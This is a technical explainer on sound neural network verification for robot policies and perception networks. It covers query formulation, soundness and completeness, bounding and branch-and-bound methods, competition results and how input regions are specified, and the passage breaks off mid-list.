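# Sound neural network verification in robotics: the properties checked and the guarantees that result

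## The question a verifier answers about a robot's network

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to show that a neural network behaves as required on every input in a stated set. The software that attempts the proof is called a verifier. Robotics particularly needs such proofs because training sets the parameters of a robot's network, and nobody can tell by reading them how the network will behave. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, name this weakness of learned controllers, along with poor performance in unfamiliar settings and vulnerability to inputs crafted to mislead them.

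Robots use neural networks in two ways. A policy maps the robot's current observation to its next action. A perception network makes an estimate from sensor data, often camera images, and passes it to the program that steers the robot. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) analyses an experimental system that uses a perception network to guide airplanes along taxiways. Requirements on a policy are usually easier to write down, since its inputs tend to be few and each has a physical meaning, while a single pixel has almost none. *NNLander-VeriF* (2022), a framework for landing aircraft by camera, called it an open challenge to express the checking of vision systems as plain input-output properties. Progress since then has been narrow in places. For example, the indoor-robot vision benchmark in *The 7th International Verification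 of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report of a yearly contest between verifiers, covers only camera movements on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre.

*Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) studies a small policy that drives a wheeled robot towards a target without a map. Seven of the policy's nine inputs are lidar readings, each giving the distance to the nearest object along one laser beam, up to one metre. The other two give the angle and distance to the target. The inputs feed two layers of 16 neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the values from the previous layer and applies ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative sums with zero. Three outputs score the actions forward, left and right, and the robot takes the highest-scoring action. An engineer might reasonably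 require that such a policy never drive forward when an obstacle is close ahead.

### What tests leave open

Testing the policy on sample readings cannot cover every reading with a near obstacle. Trying 100 values for each of the nine inputs gives 10^18 combinations, which would take more than 30,000 years on a computer that evaluates a million per second. Even then, the forward score could rise and fall again between two neighbouring grid points, and the test would miss it.

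Random tests are better suited to estimating how common failures are. After 100,000 random readings without a failure, the engineer can say with 95 per cent confidence that failures make up less than about 0.003 per cent of readings drawn the same way. But a robot that decides ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so it could still fail roughly once an hour. The readings it encounters in use will also probably be distributed differently from the test readings, because its own actions determine where it stands next. A defective policy may keep steering the robot into the readings that trigger the defect.

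### The query and its three answers

Verification turns the problem round and looks for a failure. The engineer supplies the trained network N, a condition P that picks out the input region, and a condition Q on the outputs that states the *negation* of the requirement. The query is then:

Is there an input x such that P(x) and Q(N(x)) both hold?

The negation is there because "every input in the region meets the requirement" is true exactly when no input in the region breaks it. For the rule about obstacles, with the numbers that Amir and colleagues used, the two conditions look like this:

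- P(x): the front beam reads between 0.135 and 0.185 metres, the other six beams read between 0.2 metres and 1 metre, and the target lies at any angle but is not yet within reach.
- Q(y): y_forward > y_left and y_forward > y_right.

With the strict sign ">", a tie between forward and left does not count as a failure. If the robot's code chooses forward in a tie, the collision that worried the engineer could still happen despite a proof, and the engineer should have written "≥".

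Many verifiers read such queries in a shared language, VNN-LIB. A VNN-LIB query lists inequalities over named inputs and outputs, and the network stays in a separate file, so the verifier can work on the same file the robot will run. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gave the language the formal meaning its earlier version lacked. Under that definition, a query is satisfiable (SAT) if some choice of input values makes every assertion true, and unsatisfiable (UNSAT) otherwise.

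SAT means that the policy breaks the rule for at least one set of readings in the region. The verifier returns one such set, called the counterexample, and the engineer can run the network on it to confirm that forward gets the winning score. SAT does not show how many such sets exist or how often a robot in a real corridor would encounter one.

UNSAT means that no violating input exists, so the property holds throughout the region. This result is easy to overinterpret. It applies to a single decision, and it covers an obstacle at 0.18 metres but not one at 0.19. A policy that turns left regardless of its sensor readings satisfies the property. If the engineer mistypes a bound and leaves the region empty, every network satisfies it.

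A timeout or an answer of "unknown" does not show whether the network satisfies the property. Sometimes it reflects the time limit more than the difficulty of the query. ACAS Xu, a long-standing benchmark, consists of 45 networks that issue turn advisories to help aircraft avoid collisions. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished, but the organisers of the 2026 contest allowed 116 seconds per query.

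Their scoring penalises a wrong answer far more than a failure to answer. A verifier earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for a timeout or "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. When two verifiers disagree, the one reporting a violation must supply the counterexample, and the organisers run the network on that input. That year's best entry settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, 1,982 as UNSAT and 1,182 as SAT. It left about one query in sixteen unsettled, but the benchmarks range well beyond robotics, and the share for small policies may be quite different.

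### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a false property proved. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it proves every true property. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, define the terms in essentially this way and note that other authors have used different ones. The table shows which errors soundness and completeness each rule out.

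| Verifier's answer | The property is true | The property is false |
|---|---|---|
| UNSAT | Correct | False proof: soundness rules this out |
| SAT | False alarm: completeness rules this out, and a run of the network on the supposed counterexample exposes it | Correct |
| Unknown | Missed proof: completeness rules this out, given enough time | Missed violation: neither definition rules this out |

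The missed violation at the bottom right reflects a gap in the definitions more than in the tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes PyRAT, a verifier whose developers promise a true-or-false result for ReLU networks given enough time, including when the property is false.

Neither soundness nor completeness is much use alone, since a program can be sound by always answering "unknown" or complete by always answering UNSAT. For a robot, soundness seems clearly more important, because a missed proof wastes time, whereas a false proof means deploying a defective policy with a certificate. Many useful verifiers therefore give up completeness. They quickly compute an outer bound on the network's possible outputs and answer "unknown" when the bound is too loose to rule out a violation. *FAME* (2026),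 a paper on explaining network decisions, uses "don't know" for the state in which the property is true but the verifier cannot prove it. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry in the 2026 contest, proved 544 properties using such bounds. The winner, which also splits hard queries into easier cases, proved 1,982.

### Searching for violations without proof

A gradient-based search, also known as an adversarial attack, looks for failures using less computation than a verifier. It starts from an input in the region and repeatedly makes the small change to the readings that would raise the forward score fastest relative to the others. Any violation it finds is as real as a verifier's counterexample, so the search can return SAT. But it can run out of steps or get stuck on a local peak while a violation exists elsewhere in the region, so failing to find one never justifies UNSAT.

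Amir and colleagues measured the difference in 2022. They took 780 policies for their robot, all with success rates of at least 96 per cent in training, and checked three collision rules on each, for a total of 2,340 queries. The verifier found violations in 2,126 of them, while the gradient search, with 40 steps from the centre of the region, found 1,421. An engineer who treated a failure to find a violation by gradient search as a pass would have passed 919 cases, including 705 violations. Both methods counted a violation only when forward won by a preset amount, the slack margin, so even the verifier's UNSAT answers do not rule out narrower wins. A search with many more starting points would presumably have found some of the missed violations, and the exact figures reflect this particular attack more than attacks in general.

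Searching harder for a violation still doesn't prove that none exists. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 networks to contain 206 violating inputs that adversarial attacks fail to find, and filtered out candidates that a stronger attack could find. A failed search on these networks gives the same result as a failed search on a safe network.

A search can be programmed to report UNSAT when it finds no violation. SobolBox, a sampling tool in the 2026 contest, does roughly this: it estimates the range of the outputs from samples and optimisation, and reports "unsat" if that range excludes a violation. Its developer describes those answers as "high-confidence but unsound", since the true range may be wider than the estimate. Papers also use different terms for attack-based search because they make different assumptions about what it returns when it finds no violation.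 Szász and colleagues classify it as complete but not sound, assuming that it then returns "true", so a true property always passes. Amir and colleagues call it incomplete, because their search never returns UNSAT. Both agree that failing to find a violation doesn't prove there is none. Verifiers now commonly run a quick attack first to catch easy failures, and start the slower proof only if the attack finds no violation.

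### Four claims behind one answer

An UNSAT answer on the obstacle query invites the sentence "this robot will not drive into an obstacle it can see". To get from the answer to that sentence, an engineer needs four separate claims:

- (a) The method is sound for the network as a function on real numbers.
- (b) The verifier's software implements that method correctly.
- (c) The code on the robot computes the function that the verifier examined.
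- (d) The robot and its surroundings match the model behind the query.

A proof by itself addresses only claim (a). The phrase "on real numbers" in that claim matters because computers round the results of arithmetic. Roy and colleagues point out that many verifiers treat networks as real-valued functions and so are not sound for the rounded arithmetic the code uses. Their version of VNN-LIB has a number type, *real*, for this case. Users who choose it in a query explicitly permit this treatment and accept that the result may be unsound for the running code.

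Claim (b) can fail even when the mathematics is right, because the verifier itself may have bugs. Zhou and colleagues used their planted violations to find bugs in three well-known verifiers. The risk is greater for UNSAT answers. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but an UNSAT answer normally comes with nothing an outsider could check. This is why the contest organisers name machine-readable UNSAT proofs as a long-term goal.

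Szász and colleagues prove that a bound correct for a real-valued network may not hold when that network runs on particular hardware, where even the order of additions can change the result.

Claim (d) depends on facts outside the network, because the bounds in P come from measurements of a machine. The lidar sits in the middle of the robot, whose body keeps obstacles at least 0.135 metres from the sensor. One forward step adds 5 centimetres, for a total of 0.185 metres. If a worn wheel stretches the step to 7 centimetres, or the laser passes through a glass door, the theorem about N remains true but the robot may still hit something. Amir and colleagues confirmed on the physical robot that policies with counterexamples misbehaved. Such a trial can confirm a SAT result, since one collision is enough. For UNSAT, a finite number of clean runs has the same weakness as the tests that the proof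 was supposed to improve on, so support for claim (d) has to come from measuring the robot and its sensors.

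## How a verification engine proves a property

A policy with two inputs and two neurons is small enough to verify by hand, and the proof uses the same techniques as one for a larger network. Let d be the distance to an obstacle ahead, from 0 to 0.2 metres, and let b be the bearing of the target, scaled to run from −1 on one side to 1 on the other. The policy computes:

- z1 = b + d and h1 = ReLU(z1)
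- z2 = b − d and h2 = ReLU(z2)
- m = h2 − h1 + 0.5

The output m is the margin by which the score for turning exceeds the score for driving forward. The policy is safe if m is positive for every d and b in those ranges, so the query is whether any of them give m ≤ 0. To return UNSAT, a verifier has to find a positive lower bound on m over those ranges.

### Interval bounds

The cheapest method sends ranges through the network instead of single numbers. To find the smallest possible value of a weighted sum, it takes the lower end of every input with a positive weight and the upper end of every input with a negative weight. The largest value comes from the opposite ends. ReLU then replaces a negative end of the range with zero. For the example:

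- z1 lies in [−1, 1.2], so h1 lies in [0, 1.2].
- z2 lies in [−1.2, 1], so h2 lies in [0, 1].
- m lies in [0 − 1.2 + 0.5, 1 − 0 + 0.5], which is [−0.7, 1.5].

This range includes negative numbers, so the verifier has to return "unknown". But m can't reach −0.7, because that would require h1 = 1.2 and h2 = 0 at the same input. The network gives h1 = 1.2 only at b = 1 and d = 0.2, where h2 = 0.8 and m = 0.1. Interval arithmetic includes −0.7 because it treats h1 and h2 as independent, although both depend on the same b and d.

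The method is sound because each step keeps every value that the network can produce, although it also adds some that the network can't. If this enlarged set contains no violation, the true set can't contain one either. The drawback is that the bounds loosen quickly with depth. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes the width of the intervals as growing exponentially with the number of layers, at a rate that depends on the absolute sizes of the weights.

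### Linear relaxation of ReLU

A tighter method bounds each neuron by linear functions of the inputs instead of by fixed numbers, which preserves the relationship between h1 and h2. A weighted sum of linear functions is itself linear, so it needs no approximation. ReLU needs one only when the range [l, u] of its input z includes both negative and positive values. Otherwise the neuron is *stable*, meaning that ReLU either leaves z unchanged or outputs zero over the whole range, and both are linear.

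For an unstable neuron, where l is negative and u is positive, the usual approximation traps ReLU between two straight lines. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) sets it out like this:

- The upper line joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u), which gives ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).
- The lower line passes through the origin with any slope α from 0 to 1, which gives ReLU(z) ≥ αz.

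The upper line is safe because the graph of ReLU bends upwards, so it never rises above a line segment joining two of its points. The lower line is safe because αz is at most zero when z is negative and at most z when z is positive.

In the example both neurons are unstable. Since h1 enters m with a minus sign, a lower bound on m needs the upper line for h1 and the lower line for h2:

m ≥ α(b − d) − 0.545(b + d + 1) + 0.5

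The right-hand side is linear in b and d, so its minimum lies at a corner of the input region and the verifier can compute it directly. With α = 0 the minimum is −0.7, no better than the interval bound. With α = 1.2/2.2 ≈ 0.545 the terms in b cancel, leaving −0.045 − 1.091d, which is at least −0.264. A steeper slope lowers the minimum again, to −0.809 at α = 1. The best bound from any slope is therefore −0.264, and the verifier still returns "unknown".

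A verifier that considered the second neuron alone would choose the slope α = 0, because it leaves the smallest area between the two lines when z2 runs from −1.2 to 1. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) notes that relaxations chosen neuron by neuron may not give the tightest bound on the output, and therefore optimises the parameters of all neurons together.

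Two widely used methods differ in how they set the slopes. CROWN works backwards from the output to the inputs with fixed slopes, and α-CROWN improves the slopes by gradient ascent. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so if gradient ascent stops short of the best slopes, the bound is looser but still valid.

Using the lower lines with slopes 0 and 1 together, which turns the approximation into a triangle around ReLU, would not help either. The smallest m that the triangle allows is still −0.264, at b = d = 0.2, where it allows h1 to be 0.764. The network actually computes h1 = 0.4 and m = 0.1 at that input, so the apparent violation comes entirely from the approximation.

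### Branch and bound

What remains is to divide the problem into cases. If the verifier fixes the sign of a neuron's input, ReLU becomes linear for that neuron and its approximation error vanishes. With two neurons there are four cases:

| b + d | b − d | m becomes | Smallest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 0 | at least 0 | 0.5 − 2d | 0.1 |
| at least 0 | at most 0 | 0.5 − b − d | 0.1, because b ≤ d in this case |
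| at most 0 | at most 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| at most 0 | at least 0 | 0.5 + b − d | 0.5, only at b = d = 0 |

The smallest value of m across all cases is 0.1, so no violation exists and the verifier can return UNSAT. The network reaches 0.1 at b = 1 and d = 0.2, so the bound is exact.

Splitting preserves soundness as long as the cases leave no gap. Here every pair (b, d) falls into at least one row, and pairs where b + d or b − d equals zero fall into more than one. A verifier that used strict inequalities on both sides would skip those pairs and miss any violation there.

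Branch and bound recomputes the linear bound after each split and drops any case that the bound settles, so it avoids listing all the cases. Here, a single split on b + d is enough to prove the property. When b + d is negative, h1 is zero and m is at least 0.5. When it is positive, h1 equals b + d exactly, and the lower line with slope 1 gives h2 ≥ b − d, so m ≥ 0.5 − 2d ≥ 0.1.

Splitting on b − d first would have been less effective. If the verifier kept the old range for b + d, the bound would stay at −0.264 in both halves, and the verifier would have to split again. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) argues that the rule for choosing the next neuron determines how well this kind of verification scales. The verifier can also partly make up for a poor choice by updating its other ranges. If b − d is negative,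 b + d can be at most 0.4 instead of 1.2, and this tighter range is enough to prove the property in that half. The developers of α,β-CROWN, a verifier built on these techniques, added a similar step in 2025. According to Kaulen and colleagues, it more than halved the running time when they checked the stability of neural controllers.

The second row of the table holds a difficulty that larger networks run into constantly. The formula 0.5 − b − d reaches −0.7 if b can be anything up to 1, and the proof works only because b ≤ d in that case. The verifier could pass the restriction to a linear programming solver, but doing this for thousands of cases is slow. β-CROWN adds the restriction to the bound itself, multiplied by a number β that is zero or positive:

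m ≥ 0.5 − b − d + β(b − d)

In this case b − d is never positive, so the extra term never raises the right-hand side, and the inequality holds for every permitted β. With β = 1 the right-hand side is 0.5 − 2d, which is at least 0.1. As with the slopes, the verifier can search for a good β by gradient ascent without risking a false proof. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that this turns the bounds for thousands of cases into matrix multiplications, which a graphics processor (GPU) runs in parallel.

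A verifier can also split the input region instead of the neurons. Splitting the range of b at zero works well here, because b + d can't be negative in the upper half and a linear bound then finishes the proof. Interval bounds alone would need at least nine slices of b. Input splitting suits policies with few inputs and needs much more computation as inputs are added. Halving each of the lidar policy's nine inputs once produces 512 boxes. PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

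For a ReLU network, splitting on neurons must eventually finish. Once the sign of every neuron's input is fixed, the network is linear and a linear program gives the exact answer. Branch and bound is therefore complete as well as sound, given unlimited time.

### Solving with a simplex core

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), a field that combines logical case distinctions with reasoning in a specialised theory, such as arithmetic. The solver assumes that a violation exists and tries to construct one, instead of computing bounds on the output and comparing them with zero.

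Reluplex is based on the simplex method, a standard procedure for finding values that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities. Simplex starts with values that satisfy the equations but may violate some of the inequalities, then corrects the violations one at a time. Katz and colleagues extended it to networks by giving each neuron two variables, one for its input and one for its output. During the search, the output variable may temporarily differ from the ReLU of the input variable, and the solver corrects this mismatch as it would a violated inequality.

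On the example, a violation requires h1 − h2 ≥ 0.5. A run might go as follows:

1. All variables start at zero, so h1 − h2 is too small. The solver raises h1 to 0.5.
2. Now h1 disagrees with its input, because z1 = b + d is still zero. The solver raises b to 0.5.
3. This also raises z2 = b − d to 0.5, while h2 is still zero. The solver raises h2 to 0.5.
4. The difference h1 − h2 is back to zero, and the inequality from step 1 fails again.

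The solver's repairs could continue indefinitely, so when necessary it splits on a neuron, considering the active and inactive cases separately. If both neurons are active, h1 − h2 equals 2d, so a violation needs d ≥ 0.25, which is outside the region. If only the first is active, a violation needs b + d ≥ 0.5 with b ≤ d, which again requires d ≥ 0.25. If the first is inactive, h1 is zero and h2 would have to be negative, which is impossible. Every case ends in a contradiction, so the solver returns UNSAT.

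Simplex reaches those contradictions soundly because it only rescales equations and adds them together, which leaves their set of solutions unchanged. It declares a case impossible only when some variable lies outside its limits and none of the variables that could bring it back can move any further in the direction needed. A SAT answer is also sound, because the solver gives it only when the values satisfy every equation, inequality and ReLU.

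Reluplex was a large advance in 2017. Katz and colleagues reported that earlier dedicated tools could handle only 10 to 20 neurons in a single hidden layer, while the ACAS Xu networks they verified have 300 neurons each. They proved, for example, that a network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. They also found that their solver could leave many ReLUs unsplit, or discard them altogether. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) uses the procedure as the basis of a framework for convolutional networks, which are common in image processing.

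Marabou, a later verifier from the same line of research, adds a way to measure how close an attempt is to success. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, its second version adds up the differences between the neurons' values and their correct ReLU outputs, then tries to reduce that sum. After step 1 above, the sum is 0.5, because h1 is 0.5 and should be zero. If the sum reaches zero with all the inequalities satisfied, the verifier has found a counterexample. Failing to reach zero doesn't prove that no counterexample exists, so an UNSAT answer still needs a contradiction in every case.

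NeuralSAT combines the two approaches, using linear bounds inside an SMT-style search. When it finds that a combination of neuron states is impossible, it records the combination and skips every later case that contains it. In the example, one such combination is h1 inactive and h2 strictly active. In a network with hundreds of neurons, ruling out one pair of states would remove a quarter of all patterns.

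### Why exact answers become expensive

Katz and colleagues showed that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Roughly, a claimed violation is easy to check, but a method that found violations quickly for every network could also quickly solve a large family of problems for which no fast method is known. The proof translates 3-SAT into a verification problem. 3-SAT is the problem of assigning true or false to variables so that every clause in a list holds, where a clause holds if at least one of its three conditions is met.

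The contest reports by Kaulen and colleagues and by Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark that turns 3-SAT problems into networks, and its dimensions suggest a simple construction. Each variable is an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. The clause "x1, or not x2, or x3" becomes the neuron ReLU(x2 − x1 − x3), which outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. One output of the network, y1, is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so y1 ≥ 1 exactly when every clause is true.

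Fractional inputs such as 0.5 could satisfy the query without representing a true/false assignment. To rule them out, each variable also contributes ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. A second output, y2, sums these terms, and the query requires y2 ≤ 0. This converts a 3-SAT problem with v variables and c clauses into a network with one hidden layer of c + 2v neurons, and the query is SAT exactly when the original problem has a solution. Any verifier that answered all such queries quickly would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

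The result also explains why an UNSAT answer is hard to check independently. No known form of evidence is as short as a counterexample and works for every UNSAT answer, and most complexity theorists doubt that one exists.

In the worst case, each extra neuron doubles the number of cases to check. The 32 neurons in the policy studied by Amir and colleagues allow about 4.3 billion patterns of active and inactive states, and the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network allow about 2 × 10^90. No verifier checks every pattern. Verifiers mostly work by showing that a neuron is stable throughout the region, or that a bound settles a large group of patterns together. Four of the entries from 2026 settled all 100 queries in the 3-SAT benchmark, which uses up to 100 variables.

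The number of unstable neurons therefore affects the difficulty of a proof more than the size of the network does. A benchmark called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has fewer stable neurons, which makes the property harder to prove. A wider input region also makes the proof harder, because more neurons can switch between active and inactive.

Larger networks can still be harder to verify, but the parameter count doesn't reliably predict how long a proof will take. The 2026 contest report includes a test of α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, with 10,000 queries each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. On one pair of networks, α,β-CROWN timed out on 6.6 per cent of queries for the standard version and 14.3 per cent for a wider version. On another pair, trained for larger disturbances, it timed out on about 1.3 per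 cent for both versions.

### Which tools lead, and on what

α,β-CROWN has won the yearly contest every time since 2021. In 2025 it scored 1,566.9 out of a possible 1,600 points, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. In 2026, with 24 benchmarks in the main track instead of 16, it scored 2,344 out of 2,400. Marabou was not among the 13 tools that year. Both contest reports note that the strongest entries rely on the same combination of linear bounds and branch and bound on GPUs.

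Vibecheck was the surprise runner-up in 2026, with 2,278.6 points. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. Bak and developers of several other entries are among the contest's organisers, though the organisers publish the result files and scoring scripts. PyRAT came third and NeuralSAT fourth.

The table gives the best 2026 result on each benchmark from robotics or control. "Inputs" is the number of quantities that vary within a query, and the last column gives the number of sound verifiers that reached the best result.

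| Benchmark | Task | Parameters per network | Inputs | Queries | UNSAT / SAT | Verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Turn advisories for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 / 47 | 3 |
| cersyve | Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 | 6 / 6 | 3 |
| LSNC-ReLU | Stability of a quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 | 80 | 68 / 12 | 2 |
| LinearizeNN | Steering a taxiing aircraft by camera | 203,000 | 4 | 60 | 59 / 1 | 8 |
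| MetaRoom | Recognising indoor objects as the camera moves | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 100 | 93 / 6 | 3 |

ACAS Xu no longer separates the leading tools. α,β-CROWN answered most of its queries in under three seconds each. The smallest network in the table, from LSNC-ReLU, was one of the hardest to verify. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of its 68 properties, and PyRAT proved none, although it did well almost everywhere else. α,β-CROWN also settled all 18 queries on VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of those queries allow only a single pixel to change, whereas the LSNC-ReLU queries cover whole bands of states around the quadrotor's target.

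Splitting also contributes a lot on control problems. SuperSimple, which never splits, proved 54 of the 139 provable ACAS Xu properties, 14 of the 59 in LinearizeNN and none of the six in cersyve. On a malware-detection benchmark, it proved 120 out of 121. Bounds alone may be enough when the region contains only small disturbances around one example, but a robot's safety rule usually must cover a wide range of states.

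A smaller track added 50 queries on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front. α,β-CROWN answered all of them, 34 with UNSAT. Vibecheck and PyRAT each returned counterexamples for 17, so at least one query must have received both UNSAT and a counterexample. The organisers penalised neither answer, presumably because rounding left the counterexample within their tolerance of 0.0001.

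### Tighter relaxations and more processors

A tighter relaxation can remove the need for a split. In the example, the approximation failed because it treated each neuron separately, and adding one inequality that links the neurons fixes this. The inputs b + d and b − d differ by 2d, and ReLU never increases a difference, so h1 − h2 ≤ 2d. Therefore m ≥ 0.5 − 2d ≥ 0.1. The inequality is sound because it excludes only combinations of values that the network can't produce.

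Finding such inequalities for every group of neurons in a large network would take more time than it saves by avoiding splits. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) therefore studies relaxing neurons jointly only in part. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) instead replaces the triangular approximation of ReLU with what it calls an absolute-split relaxation. A verifier may recompute its bounds thousands of times in a single query, so either kind of improvement must save at least as much computing time as it adds.

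Memory also limits verification, because a GPU has to hold both the network's weights and the matrices that express each bound in terms of the inputs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested two ways of splitting this memory load across two GPUs, both adapted from methods used to train large models.

Tensor parallelism divides the weights and the bound matrices across GPUs. On a network with a single very wide hidden layer, it cut peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes per GPU. In deeper networks, computing exact bounds for the neurons in the middle would require constant communication between GPUs, so the method uses intervals there instead. The bounds remained sound but could become useless. On one six-layer network, they differed from the single-GPU values by more than 700.

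Fully sharded data parallelism splits only the stored weights across GPUs and reassembles each layer's weights just before use. Its bounds were bit-identical to the single-GPU bounds, and peak memory on wide networks fell by 34 to 39 per cent. The verifier also completed an UNSAT proof for a large image classifier using this method. After early runs suggested a 27-fold advantage, Vorobyov and Ilyushin noticed that the two set-ups were processing different numbers of cases and gave them the same workload.

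None of this matters for a policy with 32 neurons, which fits on any processor. It could matter for the camera networks that robots use, but dividing the weights won't be enough, because most of the memory during branch and bound went to the adjustable slopes, which the verifier has to store for every unstable neuron in every open case.

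## The input region and the situations it covers

A verifier proves a property only over the input region the engineer specifies. In the two-neuron example, the obstacle distance d ranged from 0 to 0.2 metres, and the margin m by which turning outscores driving forward was always at least 0.1. If the engineer extends the range to 0.3 metres, the verifier can return the counterexample d = b = 0.3, where h1 = 0.6, h2 = 0 and m = −0.1. For the same network, the answer changes from UNSAT to SAT as soon as the range of d reaches 0.25.

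The counterexample may not be a defect. The policy drives forward with an obstacle 0.3 metres ahead, but a robot that moves 5 centimetres per step has room to do that. A policy that always turned away at 0.3 metres might never get through a narrow doorway. To decide whether to retrain the network or shrink the region, the engineer needs to know how the robot moves, and the query doesn't include that information.

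### Boxes, linear constraints and balls

The simplest region is a box, which gives each of the n inputs its own range:

lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for i = 1, …, n

Boxes suit policies with a few physical inputs, because the limits can come from a sensor's data sheet or the robot's top speed. Amir and colleagues used a box to check the lidar rule. A box leaves out any situation in which an input is outside its range, and it includes every combination of values inside the ranges, including impossible ones. For example, a cruise control's inputs might include the car's own speed v, from 0 to 50 metres per second, and the relative speed r of the car ahead, from −50 to 50. The box then contains v = 0 and r = −50, which means that the car ahead is reversing at 180 kilometres per hour towards a stationary car.

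Linear constraints can remove such combinations:

l ≤ x ≤ u and Ax ≤ c

Each row of the matrix A encodes one relation between the inputs. The speed of the car ahead is v + r, so requiring 0 ≤ v + r ≤ 50 removes exactly half of the speed pairs in the box. This form suits controllers whose inputs depend on one another, such as relative speeds or successive readings from one sensor. It can't express curved relations exactly. For example, an obstacle's sideways offset is its distance times the sine of its bearing. The engineer has to enclose that curve between straight lines, which lets in some impossible readings. A few recent verifiers accept polynomial constraints directly, as Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) note in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*.

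A norm ball contains every input within a distance ε of a recorded input x*:

‖x − x*‖ₚ ≤ ε

The number p determines how to measure the distance. With p = ∞, the distance is the largest change in any single input, so the ball is a small box centred on x*. With p = 2, it is the straight-line distance.

Balls are common for perception networks because nobody can list the pixel ranges that amount to "a door". The engineer takes a recorded image x* and requires the output to stay within δ of f(x*) for every input x in a ball of radius ε around it, so ‖f(x) − f(x*)‖ ≤ δ. The ball covers small sensor noise but not a slight camera shift that changes some pixels by more than ε. The property also compares the network's outputs only with its own output at x*, which may be incorrect. Szász and colleagues, for instance, require a classifier to keep the label it gives x*. If that label is wrong, an UNSAT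 answer proves that the network is wrong throughout the ball.

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, point out that the inputs a network will encounter in use are rarely defined with mathematical precision. Specifications therefore often use small regions around the training examples instead. The gaps between these regions can be very large. Covering the input space of a network with five inputs, each scaled to a range of width 1, takes 20⁵ = 3.2 million balls of radius 0.025, even with p = ∞. For images with thousands of pixels, complete coverage is infeasible.

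Engineers also build input regions from the states that the closed-loop system can reach, from a camera model, or by dividing the whole input space into pieces.

### Missing situations, impossible readings and empty regions

The most dangerous fault in an input region is leaving out something the robot will encounter, which can easily happen if sensor error is forgotten. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, give the example of a car that a network has to keep on a road in a crosswind. The road extends 3 metres either side of its centre line, and the position sensor can be off by 0.25 metres. A car that is still on the road can therefore produce readings up to 3.25 metres from the centre line, and the region allows that much for both the current reading x and the previous reading y. A limit of 3 metres would leave out some readings from a car near the edge, where steering matters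 most.

The output property in this example allows for the same errors. The network outputs a change in sideways velocity, c, and has to satisfy:

|c + 2x − y| < 1.25

If the readings were perfect and the wind stayed constant, 2x − y + c would be the car's next position. A change in the wind can move the car up to 1 metre from that position, so the position predicted from perfect readings has to be within 2 metres of the centre. Errors in the two readings can change the prediction by up to 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75 metres, so the value computed from the actual readings has to be within 1.25 metres of the centre.

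Engineers can easily check the input region for missing situations by using recorded drives. They count the recorded inputs that should fall under the rule but lie outside the region. A single such input shows that the region is incomplete, but a count of zero doesn't rule out situations that the recordings also missed.

If the region includes impossible readings, a proof still holds for the real situations inside it, but a counterexample may describe something that can't happen. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes/no input that the software encodes as 0 or 1. The usual region, 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, also contains meaningless values such as 0.97. The exact condition, "x = 0 or x = 1", splits the query in two, and ten such inputs would produce 1,024 cases. An engineer might reasonably try the loose region first and use the exact one only if the counterexample is meaningless.

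Excluding readings as impossible is risky because sensors fail. If a loose cable makes a distance sensor jump between zero and its maximum, a proof that covers only smooth readings no longer applies. A wider region would cover this fault, if the network can satisfy the property there.

Every network passes verification if the input region is empty, which can happen when linear constraints conflict or a limit is mistyped. To detect an empty region, the engineer can run the query without the output condition. If the verifier returns UNSAT, no input satisfies the region's conditions. For a box with linear constraints, this check is a single linear program and takes far less time than the proof.

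### From physical units to network inputs

Networks usually train better when all inputs have similar sizes, so the surrounding code converts metres and radians to small numbers without units. The verifier examines only the network, and the region has to use the converted numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues call the resulting mismatch between the engineer's quantities and the network's the *embedding gap*. They divide a full safety argument into three proofs:

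- The network satisfies a property stated in converted numbers.
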